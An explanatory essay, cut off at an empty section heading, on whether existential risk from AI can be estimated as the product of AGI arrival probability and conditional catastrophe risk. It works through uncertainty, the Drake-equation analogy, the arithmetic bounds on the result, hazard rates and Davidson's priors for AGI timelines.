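# Can existential risk from AI be calculated when the chance of AGI by a given date is deeply uncertain?

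## What does an AI risk calculation multiply, and what is the objection to it?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or some other permanent disaster for humanity. Researchers, forecasters and some of the people who build AI systems have tried to estimate this risk. Many of their estimates take the probability that a certain kind of AI arrives by a certain date and multiply it by the probability of catastrophe if it does. Critics reply that nobody has a sound way to obtain the first probability, so the calculation can give whatever answer its maker prefers.

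### The calculation and its terms

AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. Some definitions are stricter or looser, so a forecast of AGI means little until the forecaster states which one applies. ASI (superintelligence) is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A terrible war would not count if civilisation recovered from it.

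An estimate also needs a specified period, such as from now to 2050. A 4% risk over ten years is a higher average annual risk than a 4% risk over a century.

The probabilities involved are degrees of belief, called credences. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in rain tomorrow thinks rain somewhat less likely than not. Two people with different information can hold different credences about the same event without either having made a mistake. A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another occurs. For example, a driver's chance of dying on the road this year is small, but her chance of dying given a head-on collision at motorway speed is much larger. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first.

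Applied to AI, this rule gives the simplest model of the risk:

R = p × q

The arrival probability, p, is the chance that someone builds AGI, as defined, within the window. The conditional risk, q, is the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, given that someone does. The total risk, R, is the product of the two. Suppose a forecaster takes a window ending in 2050 and estimates p = 0.4 and q = 0.1. Then R = 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4%. Of a hundred imagined futures, forty contain AGI by 2050, and four of those forty end in catastrophe. The other sixty add nothing to the total, because the calculation excludes any existential danger from AI that falls short of AGI, or from AGI that arrives after 2050.

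An early example of p and q appears in *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. One commenter recalled that the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the chance of AI by 2100 near 50%, and the existential risk conditional on it at about 20%. The product is 10%. Bostrom did not give these figures in the thread himself.

R is a probability and does not yet measure how much is at stake. For that, one multiplies by a severity term, L, the size of the loss if the catastrophe happens:

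expected loss = p × q × L

If L is the death of 8 billion people, the forecaster's 4% gives an expected loss of 320 million lives. Lowering p from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the expected loss by 80 million lives, so a seemingly small disagreement about when AGI will arrive makes a large difference to the result. L is larger still if it includes future generations.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion were already using this arithmetic and disagreeing about it. One argued that a 0.1% chance of killing everyone was morally equivalent to the certain death of 6.5 million people. Another replied that if the same AI also had a 0.2% chance of saving all of humanity, the same multiplication would make it wrong not to switch it on. The expected loss from an action is of little use in deciding whether to take it until it is compared with the expected loss from the alternatives, including doing nothing.

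### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The doubt about p draws on a distinction that the American economist Frank Knight (1921) made in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* between risk and uncertainty, words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. He used "risk" only for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with a perfect die, or from statistics of past experience. One of his examples is the champagne trade. Nobody can say which bottle will burst in the cellar, but a practically constant share of them does, so the producer treats breakage as a fixed cost, like labour or materials. Similarly, a fire insurer cannot tell which house will burn but can predict the losses on many thousands of houses fairly well.

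Knight calls a situation uncertain when nobody can assemble a group of similar cases, usually because the situation is too unusual. For example, a manufacturer planning a new kind of product has to judge how much the factory will yield and what buyers will want by the time the goods are ready. Her judgment may be good, but she has no table of past cases to base it on.

Knight observed that a person facing a single decision under this kind of uncertainty still expresses the value of an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, and then feels toward it as toward any other probability. He wrote that when only one instance is at issue, the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct. He added that decisions are rarely this isolated unless they stake a person's whole fortune or life. The decision to build AGI looks more like that exception than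 like the champagne cellar. But Knight was describing how people behave, and acting on a number does not show that they have good grounds for it.

Policy analysts later adopted a broader term, deep uncertainty, for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, which model or probabilities apply. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research organisation RAND, made it the setting for long-term policy analysis, and water planners have since taken it up, as in *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*. For example, the size of reservoir a town should build depends on rainfall and population fifty years from now, but the engineers may disagree about which climate model to trust, what will drive the town's growth, and what figures to use for either. Climate change as a whole is the standard example, as in a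 profile of Robert Lempert in Scientia (2018). The profile also reports that deep uncertainty leads people in a diverse society to embrace the predictions that best justify the solutions they already prefer.

The arrival of AGI fits both descriptions. Nobody has built it before, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Forecasters also disagree about what drives progress towards AGI, and even about what would count as AGI.

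### The objection

The complaint against the calculation runs together three claims, each offered as a consequence of the one before:

1. The arrival probability p has no defensible estimate.
2. Therefore the total risk R can take any value.
3. Therefore the calculation is useless.

The three claims need separate tests because they are of different kinds. The claim that p has no defensible estimate is about forecasting and what justifies a probability, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued it at length. The claim that an unknown p lets R take any value is a matter of arithmetic. Whether the calculation is useless depends on what somebody wants to do with the result. A person can accept that p has no defensible estimate and still reject both conclusions drawn from it, and the critics themselves have not always asserted all three claims.

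### Where the objection comes from

The argument is older than the debate about AI. Its best-known target is the Drake equation, which the astrophysicist Frank Drake devised in 1961 for a meeting on the search for extraterrestrial life. It multiplies a series of factors to give N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we might detect. In one common version:

N = S × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × fL

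S is the number of stars in the Milky Way, fp the fraction of them with planets, and ne the number of planets per star that could support life. fl is the fraction of those planets on which life evolves, fi the fraction on which intelligent life evolves, fc the fraction that communicates, and fL the fraction of the planet's life during which the communicating civilisation exists. Drake said the list began as an agenda. He wrote down everything one would need to know to predict how hard it would be to detect extraterrestrial life, and noticed that multiplying the items gave a number.

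The trouble is easy to reproduce. Take 100 billion stars and set each of the six other factors at one in ten, and N comes out at 100,000 civilisations. Set each at one in a hundred and N falls to 0.1, which suggests that a galaxy like ours would usually contain none. For the factors that concern life and intelligence, nobody has the evidence to rule out either guess. (Later researchers reworked the equation with probability distributions in place of single guesses.)

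The novelist Michael Crichton made this a general criticism of the equation in *Aliens Cause Global Warming* (2003), a lecture at the California Institute of Technology. He said that none of the terms can be known and most cannot even be estimated, so the only way to work the equation is to fill it with guesses, which merely express prejudice. The result can therefore be anything from billions to zero, and "an expression that can mean anything means nothing." The objection to AI risk estimates follows the same steps: the inputs cannot be defended, so the calculation can produce any output, so it is useless. Crichton accepted that untestable theories may have heuristic value, but he said the equation had nothing to do with science.

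Crichton then applied the argument to nuclear war. In 1983 a team that included Richard Turco and Carl Sagan had estimated how much smoke and dust from a nuclear war would cool the Earth. Crichton paraphrased their work as another long product (the number of warheads, their size, the flammability of the targets and so on) and complained that none of its variables could be determined either. The comparison holds for some of the terms, such as how much smoke burning cities would produce, but not for the number and size of the warheads, which the scientists assumed in order to estimate what a war of a given size would do. Their estimate was conditional, like q, so not knowing whether a war will happen does not affect it. The lecture also drew hostile replies. Crooked Timber's blog post *Science and pseudoscience* called its reasoning specious and objected most to the contorted way Crichton got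 from extraterrestrials to global warming.

By 2010 the same dispute had reached AI. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit, had been warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. On 29 October Ben Goertzel, a researcher who was himself trying to build AGI, published a critical essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He reconstructed the institute's idea as a chain of likelihoods. If someone builds an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design, it will probably improve itself very fast, and the result will probably be a superhuman system whose values leave no room for humans. Goertzel thought the reasoning was sensible for anyone who accepted the premises, but he did not accept them. He still agreed, on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben (2010), that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity.

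Three days later a LessWrong member replied with *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, the post that opened the discussion mentioned above. It asked the institute to set out, "concisely and mathematically", the decision procedure that had led it to put friendly AI first, together with its probability distributions and the reasoning behind them. In a comment on the post, signed with his name, Goertzel predicted that, given current knowledge of the premises, the probability distribution on the conclusion would be so broad that hardly anything would follow with confidence. It would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency about the safety of AGI. So Goertzel held something close to the first two claims, about the whole argument and not only about arrival dates, but he did not go as far as the third. He considered a very broad distribution to be a finding, which counted against confident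 people on both sides.

Another commenter in the thread came closer to the current objection. This commenter wrote that one can break the possibilities into small pieces and give each a probability, but those probabilities are only order-of-magnitude estimates from human intuition. The commenter added that no one can strongly defend a probability for each event without data, and there will be no data until the danger has either destroyed us or passed. The writer of a reply conceded the point about data but still asked for the formula. He wanted variables into which people could put their own values, rather than probabilities that would survive peer review, so that they could see what their beliefs implied and compare AI with other existential risks.

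Uri Kartoun made a similar request some years later, apparently without reference to that thread, in a letter to Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society. The exchange appears in *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*. Responding to an October 2017 column by the software engineer David Lorge Parnas, Kartoun proposed that computer scientists develop a counterpart to Drake's equation for the risks of AI before the technology became widespread. He admitted that the risk would be hard to measure, but hoped that an equation would stimulate scientific debate. Parnas answered that "artificial intelligence" had never been properly defined, and that without a definition "no formula can reliably predict the risk of using it."

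Parnas worried about untrustworthy programs and did not share the fear that AI would make humans superfluous. But his reply also applies to R = p × q, because p and q have to refer to the same kind of AI. A forecaster who takes p from a survey about AI that can pass a set of exams, and q from an argument about AI that can outmanoeuvre governments, is multiplying probabilities about two different things. Defining AGI fixes this mismatch, but it may still be impossible to estimate when AGI, so defined, will arrive.

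Soon after the release of ChatGPT, the blogger Rohit Krishnan supplied the kind of equation that Kartoun had asked for. His "Strange equation", from the Strange Loop Canon essay *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, multiplies nine probabilities to give the chance of what he called scary AI: that the AI has real intelligence, is agentic (has goals of its own and acts on them), can act in the world, is uncontrollable, is unique (has no rivals of its kind), has an alien morality, improves itself, is deceptive, and develops fast. If every factor is 50%, the product is about 0.2%. If every factor is 90%, it is about 39%. Krishnan's own figures gave a result well below most other estimates, and he invited readers to enter their own.

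He did not expect the answer to be very precise, and wrote of an enormous amount of Knightian uncertainty in how AI would develop. Like Drake, he found much of the value in listing the factors. He had begun the essay thinking that worries about AI safety were silly, but making the list changed his mind somewhat and left him far more sympathetic to the people who had those worries.

Readers still objected to the arithmetic. Krishnan replied to the first dozen comments that he had treated the nine factors as independent, but granted that they would tend to be correlated for an extremely capable AI. Another objection came from a reader who thought the analogy with the Drake equation failed because astronomers' actions do not affect the number of habitable planets, whereas people can respond to each danger on Krishnan's list, possibly with the help of other AI systems, and so change the probabilities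 that the equation treats as given.

Krishnan's equation also does not specify a time period. He acknowledged that most of its variables could be treated as functions of time, and that an AI smarter than humans and able to improve itself would probably come eventually. Without a deadline, the factor for real intelligence can approach certainty, leaving little to dispute about arrival. But calculating the risk by 2040 or 2050 is difficult because it requires a probability of arrival by then.

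## Can one unknown input produce any level of risk?

If nobody can supply that probability, and any value of p from 0 to 1 is as defensible as any other, then according to the objection, R could also take any value. Whether it could is a question of arithmetic and does not depend on who is right about AGI.

### The ceiling on R

No probability exceeds 1, so p × q is never larger than q. If q = 10%, R ranges from 0, if AGI is certain not to arrive, to 10%, if it is certain to arrive. Anyone who puts the total risk at 20% on this model must believe that q is at least 20%. A sceptic can challenge that belief without any opinion about when AGI will arrive.

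R cannot be larger than p either, which matters for very high estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, contrasts two computer scientists: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. If 99% is the total risk, p and q must both be at least 0.99. A forecaster who sees more than a 1% chance that AGI won't arrive by the given date has to give a lower figure, however dangerous she thinks AGI would be.

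There is no such limit at the bottom of the range. With q = 0.1, a p of one in a million gives a total risk of one in ten million, and a smaller p gives a smaller risk. An unknown p therefore leaves more room for dismissing the risk than for exaggerating it. An alarmed forecaster can raise p only to 1, which makes the total risk equal to q.

The Drake equation works the same way when only one of its factors is unknown. With 100 billion stars again and five of the six other factors set at one in ten, N can be anything from 0 to 1 million, depending on the fraction of suitable planets on which life evolves. Crichton's range ran from zero to billions because he treated all the factors as guesses at once.

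### Catastrophe from AI short of AGI

The simple model assigns no risk to futures in which AGI does not arrive, which is probably too optimistic. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists several ways in which systems close to AGI could make the world more dangerous. Specialised AI could help more people produce new and deadlier biological weapons or control large swarms of autonomous drones. It could also destabilise politics, or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to cause a major war. Bostrom gives these as reasons why death rates might rise around the time AGI becomes possible. Most such disasters would not be existential, but if a forecaster thinks one might be, the model needs another term for the risk in futures without AGI.

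Let r be the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI within the window, given that nobody builds AGI within it. Either somebody builds AGI in the window or nobody does, so the total risk is the sum of the two cases:

R = p × q + (1 − p) × r

If q = 0.1 and r = 0.01, R is 1% when p = 0 and 10% when p = 1. At p = 0.4 it is 4.6%, compared with 4% in the simple model. R is now a weighted average of q and r, so it always lies between them, and changing p can change R by at most their difference. If a forecaster thinks the weaker systems are nearly as dangerous as AGI, her estimate of R hardly depends on p.

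Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues the goals its developers intend, could counter new bioweapons and help states avoid war. Someone who is confident that AGI would be aligned, but worried about what people will do with lesser systems in the meantime, could even put r above q. Then r is the ceiling on the total risk and q is the floor, so a higher p lowers the total.

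The value of r is also a guess, but the risk has a floor as long as both r and q are above zero. The extra term also makes the calculation less sensitive to the definition of AGI. Suppose six out of a hundred futures end in a catastrophe caused by AI. On a loose definition, sixty futures contain AGI, including all six that end in catastrophe, so p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and r = 0. On a stricter definition, only forty futures contain AGI, and five of them end in catastrophe. The sixth catastrophe is among the other sixty futures, so p = 0.4, q = 0.125 and r is about 0.017. The full formula gives 6% on both definitions, but p × q alone gives 5% on the stricter one because it leaves out the catastrophe that happened without AGI.

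### Absolute and relative spread

R can still vary a good deal below the ceiling. If we hold q at 0.1, ignore r, and vary p from 0.05 to 0.6, R ranges from 0.5% to 6%. This is a difference of 5.5 percentage points, or a twelvefold difference, and the two descriptions can leave very different impressions.

The twelvefold ratio comes entirely from p, since 0.6 is twelve times 0.05, and it stays the same whatever q is. The difference in percentage points depends on q. If q is only 0.001, the same range of p takes R from 0.005% to 0.06%, which is still twelvefold but amounts to about one-twentieth of a percentage point. If q is 0.5, R runs from 2.5% to 30%. A critic who says that estimates of p make the answer vary by a factor of twelve has therefore not yet shown that the variation is large enough to matter. (The floor also reduces the ratio. With r = 0.01 and q = 0.1, R runs from 1.45% to 6.4%,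 a little over fourfold.)

If q also varies, from 0.01 to 0.5, R ranges from 0.05% to 30%. This 600-fold range is the product of the twelvefold range of p and the fiftyfold range of q. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each input's share can be compared. The base-10 logarithms of 12, 50 and 600 are about 1.08, 1.70 and 2.78, so on a logarithmic scale p contributes about two fifths of the range and q contributes the rest. Even if p were known exactly, R would still have a fiftyfold range.

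These ranges are invented, but some real ones are similar. In 2023 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy held an essay contest to find considerations that might change its views on AI, with one question about p and another about q. Its announcement gave the range of the judges' credences (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Their credences in AGI by January 2043 ran from about 10% to about 45%, where AGI meant roughly AI that people can cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks. Their credences in existential catastrophe, conditional on AGI by 2070, ran from about 5% to about 50%. The highest credence was therefore 4.5 times the lowest for p and ten times the lowest for q, so on a log scale p again accounts for about two fifths of the combined spread. Multiplying these figures would not give the total risk, because the two questions have different deadlines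 and the judge with the highest p may not have had the highest q.

One entry in that contest shows how q can change even when people agree about how AI will behave. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* put the probability of existential catastrophe through loss of control over an AGI system at about 6%, conditional on AGI by 2070. The figure rose to about 12% when it included every catastrophe related to AGI, including other existential risks that AI makes worse. Using the broader definition of q doubles R, whatever p is.

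A more recent survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, comes closer to separating the two inputs. It covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. All of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance of existing by 2045. Their values of p for a window ending in 2100 therefore lie between 0.5 and 1, so disagreement about p can explain at most a twofold difference in R. Yet their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 ran from 5% to 95%, a nineteenfold range. The question did not mention AI, so part of the difference may come from other dangers, such as nuclear war. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment, and some thought that it need not be a catastrophe. Still, a large part of the range probably comes from disagreement about q.

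The group also wasn't chosen for its variety, and several commenters on the survey pointed out that people who think AI harmless rarely attend such a summit. One commenter cited an earlier forecasting tournament in which domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding prediction records) estimated the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The commenter left out seven people who had answered exactly zero. The remaining estimates ranged from below one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Doubt about whether AGI will arrive by 2100 can hardly explain the low estimates. A forecaster who gave AGI at least a 5% chance of arriving by then, and put the total risk at one in a million, would have to think that AGI had at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing extinction.

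If only p is unknown, R must therefore lie between r and q. R could take any value only if the other terms were unconstrained too, so that someone could set q near 1 and r near 0. A critic may well think they are unconstrained, and the gap between Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates gives her some support. But then her objection is mainly about q, and better forecasts of AGI would not answer it. She could also make the weaker claim that a range from 0 to 10% is too wide to be useful, but whether it is depends on the decision someone has to make.

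### How the length of the window matters

So far p could take any value, but the window puts some limits on it. A person who has no idea when AGI will arrive may still think it is much more likely to arrive within a century than within a year. A hazard rate is the usual way to express this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a paper on regulating the pace of AI development, uses one for catastrophe. The hazard for a given month is the probability that the catastrophe strikes in that month if it has not struck earlier. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, but the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11%. It is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

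The same arithmetic applies to the arrival of AGI. If h is the hazard of arrival per year, and stays constant, then over a window of T years:

p = 1 − exp(−hT)

Here exp(−hT) is the probability that AGI has still not arrived after T years. Suppose one forecaster thinks h is 0.02, or roughly a 2% chance each year, and another thinks it is 0.1. Their estimates of h differ by a factor of five, but how much their estimates of p differ depends on T, the length of the window.

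| Window | p if h = 0.02 | p if h = 0.1 | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9.5% | 39% | 4.1 | 30 |
| 20 years | 33% | 86% | 2.6 | 53 |
| 75 years | 78% | 99.9% | 1.3 | 22 |
| 200 years | 98% | almost 100% | 1.02 | 2 |

Over five years, nearly all of the fivefold disagreement about h carries through to p, and so to R. With q = 0.1, one forecaster gets a total risk of just under 1% and the other gets 3.9%. Over 75 years they get 7.8% and 10%, because both think AGI will probably have arrived by then and they disagree mostly about when. The ratio between their estimates falls steadily as the window grows, but the difference in percentage points widens until around twenty years and then shrinks. Doubt about h therefore affects the absolute level of risk most over windows of a few decades, which many AI forecasts cover.

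A single belief about h can also look like two quite different forecasts. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that no longer exists, estimated a 20% chance of AGI by January 2043 and a 60% chance by January 2100. A constant hazard of between 1.1% and 1.2% a year produces both figures, and implies a chance of about 42% by 2070. The fund also put the probability of existential catastrophe through loss of control at 15%, conditional on AGI by 2070, so its total risk from AGI arriving by that date was roughly 6%. It offered a $500,000 prize for analysis that moved its 15% down to 7% or up to 35%. If the chance of AGI by 2070 stayed the same, those changes would give total risks of about 3% and 15%.

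The yearly chance of AGI could rise as companies spend more on computing power, and fall if they run out of money or ideas. The formula still works with the sum of the hazards for all the years in the window in place of hT.

A harder problem is that AGI may never be possible, or that people may never build it even if it is. With any constant hazard above zero, p approaches 1 if the window is long enough, so the formula assumes that AGI will arrive eventually. To drop that assumption, let m be the probability that AGI never arrives:

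p = (1 − m) × (1 − exp(−hT))

If m = 0.3, the two forecasters in the table get 54% and 70% over 75 years, and neither can ever exceed 70%. A longer window still reduces the effect of their disagreement about h, but not the effect of a disagreement about m. Even over a thousand years, someone who is 90% sure that machines cannot match human thought and someone who is 90% sure that they can will give very different estimates.

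If AGI might never arrive, each year without it also makes "never" more likely. Suppose h = 0.1, m = 0.3, and twenty years pass without AGI. If AGI were on its way at that rate, there would have been only a 14% chance of waiting that long, so by Bayes' rule m rises from 30% to 76%. The chance of arrival in the coming year falls from about 7% to about 2.3%. A forecaster who moves the start of the window forward each year but keeps the old p ignores this evidence.

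Some published forecasts do separate the question of whether from the question of when. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median 80% chance among experts that most of its panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. Its median arrival date of 2050 is conditional on that happening. It would be wrong to read 2050 as a 50% chance of AGI by that year, because half of 80% is 40%. (Even this is approximate, since the medians may belong to different people.)

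### When the risk depends on the date of arrival

All of these calculations treat q as one number that applies whenever AGI arrives. If an early AGI would be more dangerous than a late one, the dates matter even when p does not change. The total risk is then a sum over dates:

R = p₁ × q₁ + p₂ × q₂ + …

Each p in the sum is the probability that AGI arrives in a particular period, and the q next to it is the probability of existential catastrophe if it arrives then. (Catastrophe short of AGI would add a further term, as before.)

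Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 0.2 chance of arriving early in the window, with q = 0.3, and a 0.5 chance of arriving late, with q = 0.05. The remaining 0.3 is the chance that it does not arrive in the window. Early arrival contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% to R and late arrival contributes 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%, so R = 8.5%.

A careless calculation of p × q multiplies 0.7, the forecaster's chance of AGI within the window, by 0.175, the plain average of 0.3 and 0.05, to get 12.25%. This is too high because the plain average gives early and late arrival equal weight, although late arrival is two and a half times as likely. Weighting each q by the chance of arrival in its period gives an average of about 0.121, and 0.7 × 0.121 gives 8.5% again. So R = p × q still holds, but the correct q now depends on the forecast of arrival dates. If another forecaster agrees on the 0.7 but assigns all of it to the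 early period, R is 21%. If all of it belongs to the late period, R is 3.5%. The objection is stronger here than in the simple model because doubt about timing now affects both factors. However, R still cannot be higher than the largest q for any date, which is 30% in this example.

The main reason people give for why q might fall with delay is that there would be more time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This idea has had some influence on policy proposals. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

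McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tried to quantify the effect of delay. He wrote about ASI rather than AGI, so his figures fit the sum above only if "arrival" means the arrival of ASI. He first estimated the probability of catastrophe if somebody created ASI immediately, in 2022. With no alignment work at all, he thought it might be 90% or more. For a lower figure, he used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% for existential catastrophe from AI this century, which assumes that humanity makes a serious effort to prevent one. People had done only a little alignment work by 2022, so McAleese settled on 50%, which he called very uncertain.

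McAleese then considered how fast this figure would fall. Alignment research might get harder once the easy problems were solved, but more researchers were joining the field, and their experiments would become more relevant as AI systems became more like the ones that would eventually matter. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out, so the figure would fall steadily by about one percentage point a year and the problem would take about fifty years to solve. He defended the straight line by saying that even if progress is uneven, its average rate is still linear. But that is true of any process, and it does not show how much the next year of research would achieve.

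If q falls in this way, the hazard rate matters even over long windows. If q starts at 50% and falls by one point a year, it reaches zero after fifty years. With h = 0.02, R is then about 18%. With h = 0.1, AGI tends to arrive while it is still very dangerous, and R is about 40%. Extending the window beyond fifty years changes neither figure. If q instead stayed at 50%, the same hazard rates would give 39% and 50% over 75 years. A forecaster who believes that safety improves with time therefore needs to know more about arrival dates than one who does not.

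McAleese was mainly interested in total existential risk from all causes, which delay can increase even while it reduces R. He used a distinction from Bostrom's earlier work between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, accumulates for as long as the world remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a single dangerous event, such as the creation of the first ASI. An aligned ASI could protect humanity from other dangers, so delaying ASI also delays that protection.

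Using Ord's estimates, McAleese found that the state risks are small. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 from climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together. Adding other environmental damage and natural pandemics brings the total to about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research removes about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting adds. If these state risks were the only other dangers, a long delay would clearly reduce existential risk.

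Other new technologies are a more serious consideration. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other or unforeseen dangers of human origin add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. If ASI came first and was aligned, it might help humanity face these dangers. McAleese concluded that speeding up ASI might be better if such risks are higher than the risk from AI, or are growing. His own numbers give this limited support, because 8% spread evenly over a century is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, well below the one point he credited to alignment research. Speeding up would look better if most of the danger fell within a single decade, or if alignment research had already slowed down.

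Delay could also affect q for reasons unrelated to alignment research. McAleese worried about a hardware overhang, in which computer chips become so cheap and powerful that many organisations can afford to build ASI. More competitors would make coordination harder, and poorly funded ones might have no safety team. A war between great powers could also encourage governments to race. In either case, a later ASI might be more dangerous than an earlier one, so q would rise over at least part of the window.

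The rate of safety progress is as uncertain as the arrival date. Gan observes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk, and makes this the central unknown of his model. In his scenario, AI systems speed up AI research for about eighteen months, and a leading company that devoted all its computing power to safety during that period could halve the hazard from a given model in 2.9 months. On McAleese's line, the first halving takes 25 years. The two figures describe different circumstances, and Gan fitted his to the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than to data, but they show how little anyone can assume about how q changes over time. Gan also warns that slowing down keeps existing models in use for longer, with whatever risk they carry, so it helps only through the safety work that people do in the meantime.

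The risk may also depend on what developers do after they build AGI, not only on when they build it. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress before AGI exists, because researchers cannot yet study the system they are trying to make safe. Once they have it, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for perhaps a year, and slower progress after that. On this view, a six-month pause between building AGI and putting it to wide use could reduce the danger more than a six-month delay in building it. Two forecasters who agree on the year AGI arrives could therefore give different values of q if only one of them expects developers to pause.

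The opinions of people who work on these risks only weakly support a q that falls with time. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, people who expected AGI later tended to give lower estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Some of this correlation could arise even if none of them thought that delay makes AGI safer, because a later arrival leaves less time for a catastrophe before 2100.

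## How is the chance of AGI by a given date estimated, and how far do the estimates differ?

Forecasters estimate p, the chance of AGI by a given date, in three main ways. They reason from how long people have tried and failed to build AGI, extrapolate trends in computing power and in the tasks AI systems can do, or collect the opinions of experts and practised forecasters. The claim that p has no defensible estimate would be right if none of these methods gave any reason to prefer one value of p to another.

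### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's answer to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treated each year since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun at Dartmouth, as a trial that might have produced AGI but did not.

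Suppose every year has the same chance x of producing AGI, and nobody knows what x is. Laplace's rule starts by treating all values of x from 0 to 1 as equally likely, an application of the much-disputed principle of indifference. For a given x, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − x)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of x is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m years also fail, given that n years already have. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of success:

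p = m / (n + m + 1)

Seventy years have passed since 1956. With n = 70, the chance of AGI is 5/76, or 6.6%, within 5 years and 25/96, or 26%, within 25 years. Davidson counted 64 failures and got 16/81, or 20%, for the sixteen years to 2036. Six of those years have since passed, so the rule now gives 10/81, or 12%, for the remaining ten.

In 1956, with n = 0 and m = 1, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year, and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting in months instead of years hardly changes today's estimate for the next five years (60/901, or 6.7%), but it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first month. Davidson thought these starting odds far too high, and they inflate every later estimate.

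### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept the structure of the rule but made four of its assumptions adjustable:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures pull the estimate down. The name comes from another way to read Laplace's rule, which works as if someone had already seen one success and one failure before the research began.
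- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year, or a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/X, the formula becomes:

p = m / (n + m + X − 1)

Setting X = 2 gives Laplace's rule again. With X = 300, 64 failures and sixteen years to go, p is 16/379, or about 4%, which is roughly a fifth of the figure from Laplace's rule.

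To choose X, Davidson compared AGI with other groups of inventions, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100 for the first-trial probability, and thought it would be hard to justify anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50. His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were:

| What counts as a trial | First-trial probability 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/100, starting in 2000 |
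|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The first-trial probabilities are for a trial of one calendar year, and Davidson converted them for the other rows. The estimates in the lower rows are higher because Davidson expected both inputs to grow quickly, so many trials would fall in the years before 2036. Varying the number of virtual successes within the range he thought sensible made little difference.

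He then took a weighted average of the versions and reserved some probability for AGI being impossible. His central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100. He set the weights by intuition and said others would get different results.

An eighteenfold range is wide, but it rules out most values between 0 and 1. If people in 1956 should have expected AGI to take a few centuries, seventy years of failure is unsurprising and changes the estimate little. In Davidson's framework, a probability much below 5% for 2036 requires believing that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years from the start.

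The main limitation of Davidson's estimate is that it deliberately leaves out evidence from AI systems such as ChatGPT. Davidson asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and since heard only how much AI research people were doing and that AGI had not arrived. The result is a starting point, to which the next group of methods adds the evidence left out.

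### Trends in computing power and task length

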